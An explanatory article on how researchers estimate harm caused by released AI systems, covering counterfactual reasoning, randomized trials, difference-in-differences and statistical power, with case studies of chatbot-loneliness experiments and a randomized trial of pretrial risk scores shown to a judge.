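# Measuring the harm that AI systems cause after release

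## What it takes to show that a released AI system caused harm

Measuring the harm that an AI system causes after release means estimating how much worse off people are because it came into use. These systems range from public chatbots and writing tools to the risk scores that judges, doctors and welfare officers consult when making decisions about people. Researchers take most of their methods from medicine, economics and the evaluation of public programmes, where others have long faced the same problem of separating the effect of a new drug or law from everything else that changes people's lives at the same time.

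Suppose a company releases a chatbot in one region in the spring, and by winter the hospitals there are admitting more teenagers in psychiatric crisis. The chatbot could have caused the increase, but so could a wave of job losses among parents or a new habit among doctors of recording such cases. Anyone who blames the release has to say what would have happened to the same teenagers without it. That alternative is the *counterfactual*, and most of the difficulty is finding a believable substitute for it.

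### Harmful outputs, reported incidents and caused harm

People arguing about AI often do not distinguish between a harmful output in a test, a reported incident, and a rise in harm caused by the release. There can be strong evidence for one of these and none for the others.

Benchmarks score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, while in red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that neither method randomly assigns people to have the system or go without it, so neither yields an estimate of the system's effect on them. Red-teaming shows how badly a model can behave, which may be far from how it behaves with a typical user. A chatbot that testers can coax into giving dangerous medical advice may injure nobody if patients never ask in that way. Another may pass every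 test and still do harm because people spend their evenings with it and stop seeing friends.

High accuracy scores can also mislead about a system's effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses software that predicts, for instance, which pupils will drop out or which defendants will miss a court date. It argues that introducing such software amounts to a policy change in the school or court, and that the effect depends on what officials do with the predictions. Even perfect predictions change nothing if officials ignore them, while weak ones could still help by making officials more consistent. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) complains that researchers often treat deployment as the end of the project, and that the field does not always demand or reward rigorous checks on whether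 the deployed system helped.

Incident reports come closer to showing harm because they concern events outside the laboratory. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated (quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). An allegation is enough to meet this definition, even if the harm would have happened without the system. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Databases of this sort contain only what somebody reported publicly or chose to submit, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

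*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, concedes that its method picks up acute, alarming and legally visible events, while dependency or slow emotional damage rarely produces anything a journalist could report on a given day. *A pragmatic classification framework* argues that, because of such under-reporting, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is plausible for harm in which an AI system played some part, but it does not follow for the harm that the system added, because incident counts include harm that would have happened anyway. For example, some victims of an AI-written scam would have fallen for a human-written one that same month.

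*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates the reconstruction of one event, including its technical and organisational causes, from the analysis of many events together. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) draws a related distinction between looking for the causes of a given effect and measuring the effects of a given cause. Someone who reads the chat log after a user's death is looking for causes of that death, while someone who estimates how many more deaths follow from a release is measuring an effect. Reading the log may establish fault or reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to measure, but it cannot give the total number of deaths the release caused. A good study might show that a release added ten deaths even if nobody could identify the ten people.

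### The outcome that nobody observes

Statisticians write the problem down with two *potential outcomes* for each person. Let Y(1) stand for the person's outcome if the system reaches them, and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not. The *treatment effect* for that person is

Y(1) − Y(0).

If someone would score 60 on a loneliness scale with a chatbot and 52 without it, the chatbot's effect is to make that person 8 points lonelier. But a person either gets the chatbot this year or does not, so a researcher can observe only one of the two scores. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of Holland's examples is a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test in June measures the pupil's score after that programme, but no later test can measure what the same pupil would have scored after the ordinary one.

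When you flick a light switch and the lamp comes on, it feels as if you have observed what happens both with and without the flick. As Holland remarks, that confidence depends on assuming that the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark, and you would lose it if the lamp had already been flickering by itself. Levels of loneliness, fraud and unemployment change all the time, so comparing the months before an AI system's release with the months after it is an unreliable way to tell whether the release caused harm.

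To use this notation, researchers must also decide what "without the system" means. If one company had held back its chatbot, many of its users would have opened a rival's. Y(0) could then be the outcome with no chatbot or the outcome with the competing product, and the two give different treatment effects. Liu and colleagues discuss a "bureaucratic counterfactual" of this kind. A housing office without a predictive model still has to rank applicants, and it will use manual rules and priority categories that have their own biases. A scoring system can therefore be unfair by any absolute standard and still leave applicants better off than the office's old rules did.

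Though no one can observe the effect on one person, averages are within reach. Write E for the average over a population. Then

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

and the two terms on the right can come from different people. Some get the system and supply an estimate of E[Y(1)]; others go without and supply E[Y(0)]. There is a price, because an average can hide a great deal. If a chatbot makes nine users in ten better off by 1 point and the tenth worse off by 9, the average effect is exactly zero.

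### What randomization does

It matters very much who ends up in which group. Suppose a researcher simply compares people who use a companion chatbot with people who do not. The gap between their average scores splits into two parts:

observed gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users]).

The vertical bar means "among". The first part is the average effect on the users, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the gap that would have existed anyway. If lonely people seek out companion chatbots, the second part is positive, and the chatbot looks harmful even if it has no effect.

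In a *randomized trial*, chance decides who gets the system. Lonely people, for example, are no more likely than anyone else to get it, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the system. The chance differences are zero on average and matter less as the groups grow. Randomization also balances traits that nobody measured or thought of, which statistical adjustment for age, income or past health cannot guarantee.

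A properly randomized study can still go wrong. Participants may drop out of one group more often than the other, or the vendor may update the model halfway through, so that participants in March and participants in May use different products under the same name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both problems.

People in a randomized trial do not always follow their assignment. Suppose a researcher randomly offers a chatbot to 1,000 people and withholds it from another 1,000, and only 400 of those offered it ever open it. Comparing the two full groups gives the *intention-to-treat effect*, which is the effect of the offer whether or not people take it up. Suppose loneliness averages 2 points higher in the group with the offer. If the offer changed nothing for the 600 who ignored it, and nobody in the other group used the chatbot, then the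 400 account for the whole difference, and the average effect on them is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. It matters more to someone about to start using the product, while the intention-to-treat effect is the better starting point for a regulator considering a general release, provided that take-up would be similar.

The researcher should not regroup people by what they did and compare users with everyone else. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, explain the danger with a Brazilian trial of two kinds of breathing support, in which 117 of 1,766 patients ended up on a different treatment from the one they were randomly assigned. Clinicians switched some of these patients because they were getting worse, and others could not tolerate the first treatment. Grouping patients by the treatment they finally received would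 therefore bring back the differences in how sick they were that randomization had removed. The equivalent for a chatbot is a user who finds it upsetting and deletes it in the first week. Leaving such users out makes the product look less harmful than it is.

### Comparing changes: difference-in-differences

Companies seldom let a coin decide who gets a new product. Researchers then look for a group that happened to go without it and compare changes over time. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace this method back to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and describe it as the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today. It needs only four averages. Take a region where a company released a system and a region where it did not, and count incidents of some harm per 100,000 people:

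| | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the system | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Region without it | 80 | 95 | +15 |

A before-and-after comparison in the first region puts the effect at 30. That would be right if the rate would otherwise have stood still at 100, but the second region suggests that incidents were rising anyway. Comparing the two regions after the release gives 130 − 95 = 35, which would be right if the regions had been alike to begin with, and they were not. *Difference-in-differences* allows for both the starting gap and the general rise:

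effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)
= (130 − 100) − (95 − 80)
= 15.

The researcher uses the second region's rise to estimate what would have happened in the first region without the release. The first region would have gone from 100 to 115, but it went to 130, so the system added 15.

The estimate relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount, here a rise of 15, had neither got the system. Suppose the first region would have seen a rise of 20 anyway, perhaps because its population was younger. Its true counterfactual is then 120, the true effect is 130 − 120 = 10, and the estimate of 15 is 50% too high. If the region would have seen a rise of 35 anyway, the release prevented five incidents per 100,000. The four numbers in the table are the same in each case, so they can't show which one is true.

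Baker and colleagues therefore call the assumption "fundamentally untestable". Researchers can still collect indirect evidence by checking whether the two regions moved together in earlier years and whether they are similar in factors that affect the outcome, such as age or income. Regions that moved together for five years make a better pair than regions that did not, but they may still diverge in the sixth.

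The way places come to have an AI system is often the best reason to doubt that the system caused the harm seen there. A randomized trial makes groups comparable by assigning them by chance, but here somebody chose which places got the system. Baker and colleagues use the running example of US states deciding whether to extend public health insurance to more adults. Four of the 22 states that did so in 2014 were in the South, compared with seven of the ten that had held out, and southern and northern states differ in many ways that affect health. Similarly, a technology company may launch a system first where internet use is growing fastest, and online fraud may be growing fastest there for the same reason.

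The estimate will be too low if the "before" figure already includes harm from the system. If thousands of people in the first region had early access to a trial version, for example, some of the harm is already in the 100. The estimate also depends on whether we assume that, without the release, incidents in both regions would have risen by the same number or by the same percentage. Incidents in the second region rose by 15, or 18.75 percent. If the first region would have seen the same percentage rise, it would have reached 118.75, and the estimated effect shrinks from 15 to 11.25. Both assumptions sound reasonable, but they cannot both be true when the regions start from different levels and incidents are rising.

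Many releases reach different places or groups on different dates. This *staggered rollout* lets researchers make a series of comparisons between people who have the system and people who don't yet, but it also introduces some errors of its own. When a system is released to everyone on the same day, researchers must instead compare people who were more and less exposed to it.

### Interference and statistical power

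The comparison group no longer shows what would happen without the system if the system affects it indirectly. This is a form of *interference*, an effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of an employee who has an AI tool and shares its templates with colleagues who are supposed to be working without it. The colleagues improve, so the difference between the groups shrinks and the tool appears less effective than it is. Harm can spread in the same way. If a chatbot makes some pupils withdraw from their friends, those friends become lonelier too, including the ones in the comparison group.

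Interference can also make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose 200 equally able applicants compete for 100 jobs, and half of the applicants get an AI writing tool. If the tool's users get 60 of the jobs and the others get 40, a researcher sees a gap of 20 between the groups. But the tool created no new jobs. Its users gained ten that the others would have had, and once everyone has the tool, the split goes back to fifty-fifty. Even a carefully run small trial would therefore wrongly predict the effect of a general release. Liu and colleagues mention that interference can also occur through officials. One caseworker often decides many cases, so what they learn from the scores in some files may affect their decisions about the rest.

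Researchers usually address this by randomizing whole teams, schools or towns, so that people who affect one another end up in the same group. This leaves far fewer units to compare, which raises the second worry.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In the earlier example, the system raised incidents in a region from 120 to 130 per 100,000 people. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group, a researcher should expect about 12 incidents without the system and 13 with it. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 12 by three or four in either direction, so the trial would almost certainly find "no significant difference", even though the same effect would mean 5,000 additional incidents in a country of fifty million.

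A study that finds no harm is reassuring only if it had a fair chance of detecting harm if it existed. Liu and colleagues expect low statistical power to be a frequent problem in studies of decision systems, because effects in social settings tend to be small. When a low-powered study does find an effect, its estimate is on average too large, because only estimates inflated by chance are big enough to stand out from the noise.

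The two regions in the table may each have millions of inhabitants, but if a local event such as a police campaign shifts the rate for a whole region at once, the researcher has closer to two observations than to millions.

### Assessments by the people who want the system

The other source of knowledge about harm is the *self-reported impact assessment*, an account of the expected or observed effects of a project or system, written by or for its proponent. The *proponent* is the party that wants the project or system to go ahead, either the company that builds it or the agency or firm that plans to use it.

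Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on American environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency that plans a project with significant effects on the "quality of the human environment" must first write an *environmental impact statement* predicting those effects. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a broader scheme, in which public agencies would assess automated decision systems before acquiring them.

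Under the plan proposed by Reisman and colleagues, an agency would publish a list of its systems and assess each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affects. The public could comment, and could go to an oversight body or a court if the assessment was deficient. The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. Reisman and colleagues feared that without such oversight, agencies would treat the assessment as a formality and then forget it. They contrasted their plan with the data protection impact assessments that European law requires for some uses of personal data, because the public does not get to see those assessments.

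In support of the environmental model, they report that people credit it with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. These claims are about how officials think and what citizens know. They don't show whether the predicted effects came true, which researchers have been able to check.

Like any trial, an assessment of this kind is missing one of the outcomes it compares. Before release, nobody has observed Y(1), the outcome with the system, so the author must forecast it. After release, the author can observe Y(1) for the people the system reached but must guess Y(0), their outcome without it. In both cases the author is the system's proponent, who would like the difference to be small. The proponent also has advantages, because it knows how the system works, keeps the records of its use, and decides who gets it and when. An outsider can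 rarely run a randomized trial without the proponent's cooperation.

Reisman and colleagues asked agencies to plan, before acquiring a system, how outside researchers would get access to it once it was running. They don't make explicit how much this timing matters. If an agency starts using a system in every office at once, researchers who arrive a year later may find excellent records of what happened with it but no office that shows what would have happened without it.

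## Blocking chatbots for two weeks: a randomized test of loneliness

When almost everyone who wants a product already has it, researchers can still create a comparison group by paying some users to give it up. A *deactivation experiment* is a randomized trial in which existing users stop using a product for a time. Researchers had already run such trials on Facebook and Instagram. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one on ChatGPT and other AI assistants.

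The researchers wanted to know whether using AI for everyday tasks makes people lonelier. It could make them less lonely, since someone who finishes a report an hour early can spend that hour with friends. But it may also replace a colleague or relative whom the user would otherwise have asked for help. In Dolan's (2026) interview, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, lead author Dora Zhao explained that many earlier experiments had got people to start using AI, whereas her team wanted to study sustained use.

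### Fourteen days without AI, or one

The team screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 entered the trial. Of these participants, 84.4% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations.

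The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of 36 assistants to keep participants from switching from ChatGPT to another assistant. It also checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, including any sent from a phone. The researchers would learn that someone had used a different assistant on their phone only if the participant told them.

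The control group also stopped using chatbots, but only for a day. People who install nothing and give up nothing can easily guess that they are the comparison group, and may answer accordingly. In this trial, everyone installed the same extension and agreed to a break at the same daily rate of pay, which came to $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. Zhao and colleagues hoped that this would reduce *demand effects*, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, and that similar numbers would drop out of each group. But because the trial compares two weeks without AI to one day instead of none, its estimate is slightly too low if even one day has a lasting effect.

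OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped to fund the payments to participants through a research grant, but had no role in the design or analysis.

### A small fall in loneliness

Participants completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the break and at four points during it. The researchers compared how much each group's scores had changed since the start. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely participants' scores were spread before the trial.

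| Outcome | Difference, fourteen-day group minus one-day group (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect. For loneliness during the break, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true reduction could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. For loneliness two weeks later, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30. The second estimate is larger than the first, but the intervals are so wide that this is no reason to think the benefit was growing.

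The test found no statistically significant change in emotional state or general psychological well-being, but it did not rule out an effect. Two weeks after the break, for example, the results for emotional state were compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations.

Few people would notice a change of 0.10 standard deviations in their own loneliness. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points, that change is one point. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the fourteen-day group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, compared with 50% if there had been no effect.

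Small shifts can still matter across a population. Suppose 10% of people are lonely enough to need help. If everyone's loneliness score fell by 0.10 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 8.4%, or 16 fewer people in every thousand. But a small average change may instead reflect a much larger improvement in a few people.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the 0.10 they found. Repeated questionnaires made the estimate more precise, but an estimate below about 0.09 would still not have been statistically significant, so 0.10 may well be an overestimate. Their published plan was to compare the start of the trial with the end, but they used all the questionnaires in between as well. The planned analysis, adjusted for people who dropped out, gave a similar estimate.

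The written answers from the fourteen-day group give some support to the idea that AI had been taking the place of human contact. In 7.7% of them, participants mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. But 42.3% of the answers described little or no change in the person's social life.

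Zhao and colleagues found no relation between the fall in loneliness and how much time people had been spending on AI each day, although one might expect the heaviest users to gain most from a break if AI use crowds out contact with other people. The fall was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Perhaps habits take time to form, but early adopters also differ from latecomers in many other ways, and the study did not randomize when people opened their accounts.

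### Expectations, dropouts and volunteers

All the participants knew how long their own break was. Someone who gives up a useful tool for two weeks may expect to feel better, or may want the sacrifice to have been worthwhile. Loneliness and in-person contact were measured only by what participants wrote about themselves, so that expectation or wish could have influenced both results.

The fourteen-day group reported no clear improvement in emotional state or general well-being, which counts against a general bias toward positive answers. A bias limited to answers about social life is harder to rule out, because participants who must report every day how many people they have met could guess that the researchers are interested in it.

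At the follow-up two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. The records cover fewer people and only one product, so the self-reports may still be accurate. If they are, many participants had not gone back to their old habits, and the lower loneliness at that point may reflect their continued lower use of AI. The result would then not show that the benefit of a break lasts after people fully return to normal use.

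*Attrition*, the loss of participants before a study ends, was another problem. At the end of the two-week period, 85.9% of the fourteen-day group completed the final questionnaire, but only 74.3% of the one-day group did. The shared break was supposed to prevent such a gap. It may have failed because the fourteen-day group still had an 80-dollar bonus to earn, while the others had little reason to stay. By the follow-up two weeks later, 442 of the original 625 participants remained, and about a quarter of the fourteen-day group and a third of the one-day group were missing.

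Unequal dropout between the groups can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose loneliness fell by 0.4 standard deviations more among the missing quarter of the one-day group than among those who stayed, perhaps because the missing people were busy with new friends and stopped answering surveys. If the people missing from the other group were like the rest of that group, the one-day group's average would look too lonely by about 0.26 × 0.4 = 0.10, which is the whole estimated effect. There is no evidence that this happened, but ruling it out would require the missing answers.

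To account for missing answers, Zhao and colleagues assumed that people who left would have changed in the same way as people who stayed and had given similar answers. They also gave extra weight to remaining participants who resembled those who had left. Both methods can correct for differences that appear in the data, such as age or earlier loneliness, but not for a new friendship that began after someone's last questionnaire.

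Among participants who completed the final questionnaire, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied with their assigned break. The main comparison is by intention to treat, meaning it groups participants by the break they were assigned, whether or not they complied. Loneliness might have fallen somewhat more if everyone had complied fully.

The researchers admitted only people who would give up AI for 40 dollars a week. Someone who depends on it to write in a second language might refuse that offer, and might lose much more from a break than the volunteers did. Someone who talks to it every night might also refuse, but might gain more from a break. Randomization makes the two groups of volunteers comparable with each other, but not with people who turned the offer down.

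### Why a two-week break does not undo a release

Even a flawless version of this trial would not measure what the release of AI assistants did to loneliness. Take someone who has used ChatGPT for two years, and write Y(using) for their loneliness if they carry on, Y(stopped) for their loneliness after a two-week break, and Y(never) for what it would have been if AI assistants had never come out. Then

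effect of the break = Y(stopped) − Y(using),
effect of the release = Y(using) − Y(never).

The effect of stopping AI use is the reverse of the effect of having used it only if Y(stopped) equals Y(never). It seems unlikely that two weeks without AI is enough to give people back the lives they would have had if they had never used it. A friendship that lapsed over two years may not revive in two weeks, in which case the trial understates the harm. A user who has reorganized their job around AI may also find its absence more stressful than someone who never had it would. Participants also knew when the break would end, so they could put off tasks that a permanent ban would have forced them to do some other way.

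A trial of current users also leaves out anyone who has already given the product up because it made them miserable.

Some effects of a release reach users and non-users alike, and a trial that randomizes individuals misses them. For example, if an office closes its help desk because staff now ask chatbots their questions, participants in both groups lose the people they used to chat with there. Subtracting one group's loneliness from the other's removes that loss from the estimate. The trial can measure only how stopping chatbot use affects a person while the people around them keep using chatbots.

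If a whole town stopped using chatbots, the result could be quite different. A participant who phones a sister for advice may make the sister less lonely too, but this interference goes unrecorded because the sister is not in the trial. If everyone turned to other people for help, such calls would be more common and loneliness might fall further. A few patient colleagues might also get more questions than they could handle. Measuring these effects would require randomizing whole towns or workplaces.

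### Trials that give people a chatbot

Most other trials of chatbots and loneliness assign people to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to use text or voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. These differences had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off.

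That last result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because participants decided how much to use the chatbot. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also spend more evenings talking to a chatbot. Adjusting for loneliness at the start does not correct for this, because the breakup came later. The researchers would have had to randomize the number of minutes to estimate the effect of heavy use. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours with a chatbot.

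The first version of the paper also reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning. But every participant had a chatbot, so there was no group to show how loneliness would have changed without one.

Following people for longer still does not establish whether chatbot use makes them lonelier. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found evidence that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. An illness or a move to a new city could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

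Some trials have a group without a chatbot, and their results vary partly with when the researchers measured loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to an empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the benefit was about as large as that of talking to another person, and it recurred when participants had such conversations daily for a week.

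In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with an AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so a chatbot may briefly improve someone's mood without making them less lonely two weeks later.

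Whether Sam appears harmful in the trial depends on the counterfactual. Sam had no detectable effect on loneliness compared with the journal, but it left people lonelier than texting a fellow student did. The journal comparison is relevant when a chatbot fills time that someone would have spent alone, and the texting comparison is relevant when it replaces a friend. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, suggested that chatbots might still help more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do.

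In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days using either Replika, a companion chatbot, or word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups.

That is weak evidence of safety. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, but only roughly a 10% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, the size that Zhao and colleagues found.

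Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike gave more positive answers, but seeing it as humanlike was not significantly associated with their scores on a separate social health questionnaire. Even people's honest opinions about what a product has done for them can therefore be a poor guide to its effects.

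### Starting a habit and breaking one

A trial that asks people to start using a chatbot estimates the effect of taking one up at a researcher's request, usually while it is still a novelty. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of stopping on people with an established habit. These effects could differ even if both trials were perfect. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on people's friendships in the first three weeks but gradually weakens them over two years. A short trial of starting would find no harm, while a trial of stopping might find some if the friendships could recover quickly. If new users instead go through a lonely month before they learn to use the product sensibly, only the trial of starting would find the harm.

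The largest trial of starting personal conversations with AI did find harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction, and led people to eat dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that people generally enjoyed the conversations. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore have missed the harm.

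In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers wrote that regular conversations with chatbots might help people sort out their feelings and strengthen their relationships, or might encourage them to brood and see less of others. The researchers expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A trial this large can detect changes too small for most participants to notice, so a statistically significant harm is not necessarily a serious one.

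It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI, because the treatment group had to talk about personal matters every day and the control group had no equivalent task. Writing about worries in a diary for 28 days might also lead some people to brood. A third group that kept a diary, like the one in the British Columbia trial, could have separated the effect of the AI from that of daily reflection.

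In both the French trial and the deactivation experiment, random assignment determined who used AI more, and greater use went with more loneliness. But one trial concerned personal conversations and the other mostly practical tasks, so their agreement does not establish a single effect of "using AI". Members of the French control group could also keep their existing habits, so it was not a group without AI. Zhao and colleagues expect trials that assign people to start using AI to become harder as non-users grow scarce. The remaining non-users will also be increasingly unusual, which will make it harder to generalize from them to everyone else.

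## Giving judges a risk score in some cases and not others

A risk score can harm a defendant only through the decisions of the judge who reads it, whereas the people in the chatbot trials used the product themselves. Researchers can therefore run a randomized trial by controlling whether the judge sees the score in each case.

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the arrested person may go home until the trial. The law presumes these people innocent, so jail at this stage is meant for those who are likely to miss their court date or commit another crime. According to Liu and colleagues, more than 60% of Americans live in places where judges consult a risk assessment tool for this decision.

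Dozens of jurisdictions use one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It is a weighted checklist, much simpler than a modern AI model, based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It does not use race or sex. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula turns these into a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, also helped fund the research on the two trials described here.

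### Odd and even case numbers

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge decided all the cases. A court employee gave each new case the next number in sequence. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Only the employee who assigned the numbers knew which were coming up, so prosecutors could not time a charge to obtain or avoid a score. With or without the score, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

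The judge could accept a *signature bond*, which is a written promise to return to court, or demand cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. Some defendants pay cash bail, so it does not always lead to detention.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim results cover 1,891 people arrested in the first year, whom the researchers followed for 12 months. The table uses the counts that Imai and colleagues published. Differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

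| Outcome | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−3.5 to +4.3) |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% | +0.7 (−2.2 to +3.6) |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to +4.6) |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to +3.4) |
| New arrest for violence | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to +3.2) |

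These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include cases in which the judge had the printout but ignored it. None is statistically significant. The figures for missed court dates are also provisional. The overall rate is almost 30% in the original counts but 18% in a slightly updated version of the data.

The effects on cash bail by sex and race are just as uncertain:

| Group | Cases | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score | Difference |
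|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 20.9% | 16.2% | −4.7 (−12.4 to +2.9) |
| Men | 1,491 | 26.4% | 28.2% | +1.9 (−2.7 to +6.4) |
| Non-white | 888 | 27.3% | 26.3% | −1.0 (−6.8 to +4.8) |
| White | 1,003 | 23.4% | 25.0% | +1.7 (−3.6 to +7.0) |

Among non-white women, the judge set cash bail in 17 of the 81 cases without the score and 6 of the 73 with it. Taken alone, that drop of 13 percentage points is statistically significant. But Imai and colleagues declined to estimate separate effects for white and non-white women because there were so few women, and anyone who examines enough small groups will find a large difference by chance. They also report a hint that arrests for violent crime rose slightly among women when the judge had the score.

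### No harm, or too little data?

The trial had enough cases to show that the score did not greatly change this judge's use of bail. The results are hard to reconcile with an overall change of more than about four percentage points in either direction.

The trial was far too small to show that the score was harmless. When the judge had no score, 5.2% of defendants were arrested for violence. The interval for the score's effect runs from a fall of about a fifth in that rate to a rise of about three-fifths. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate went up to 8% or more. It would probably have missed a rise from 5% to 7%, which a court would surely want to know about.

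The printout also seems to have made the judge harsher towards some defendants and milder towards others, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average effect on bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the PSA recommendations, which exist for every case whether or not the judge saw them. Where the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. Whether these changes did any good depends on whether the right defendants were treated more harshly.

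### The harm that court records miss

When a judge keeps someone in jail and no new crime follows, the court record doesn't show whether jail prevented a crime or the person would never have committed one and lost their freedom needlessly. If the judge wrongly releases someone, the mistake shows up as a missed hearing or a new arrest. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem* because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. It makes a harsh judge look good, since people in jail cannot miss court or reoffend on the street.

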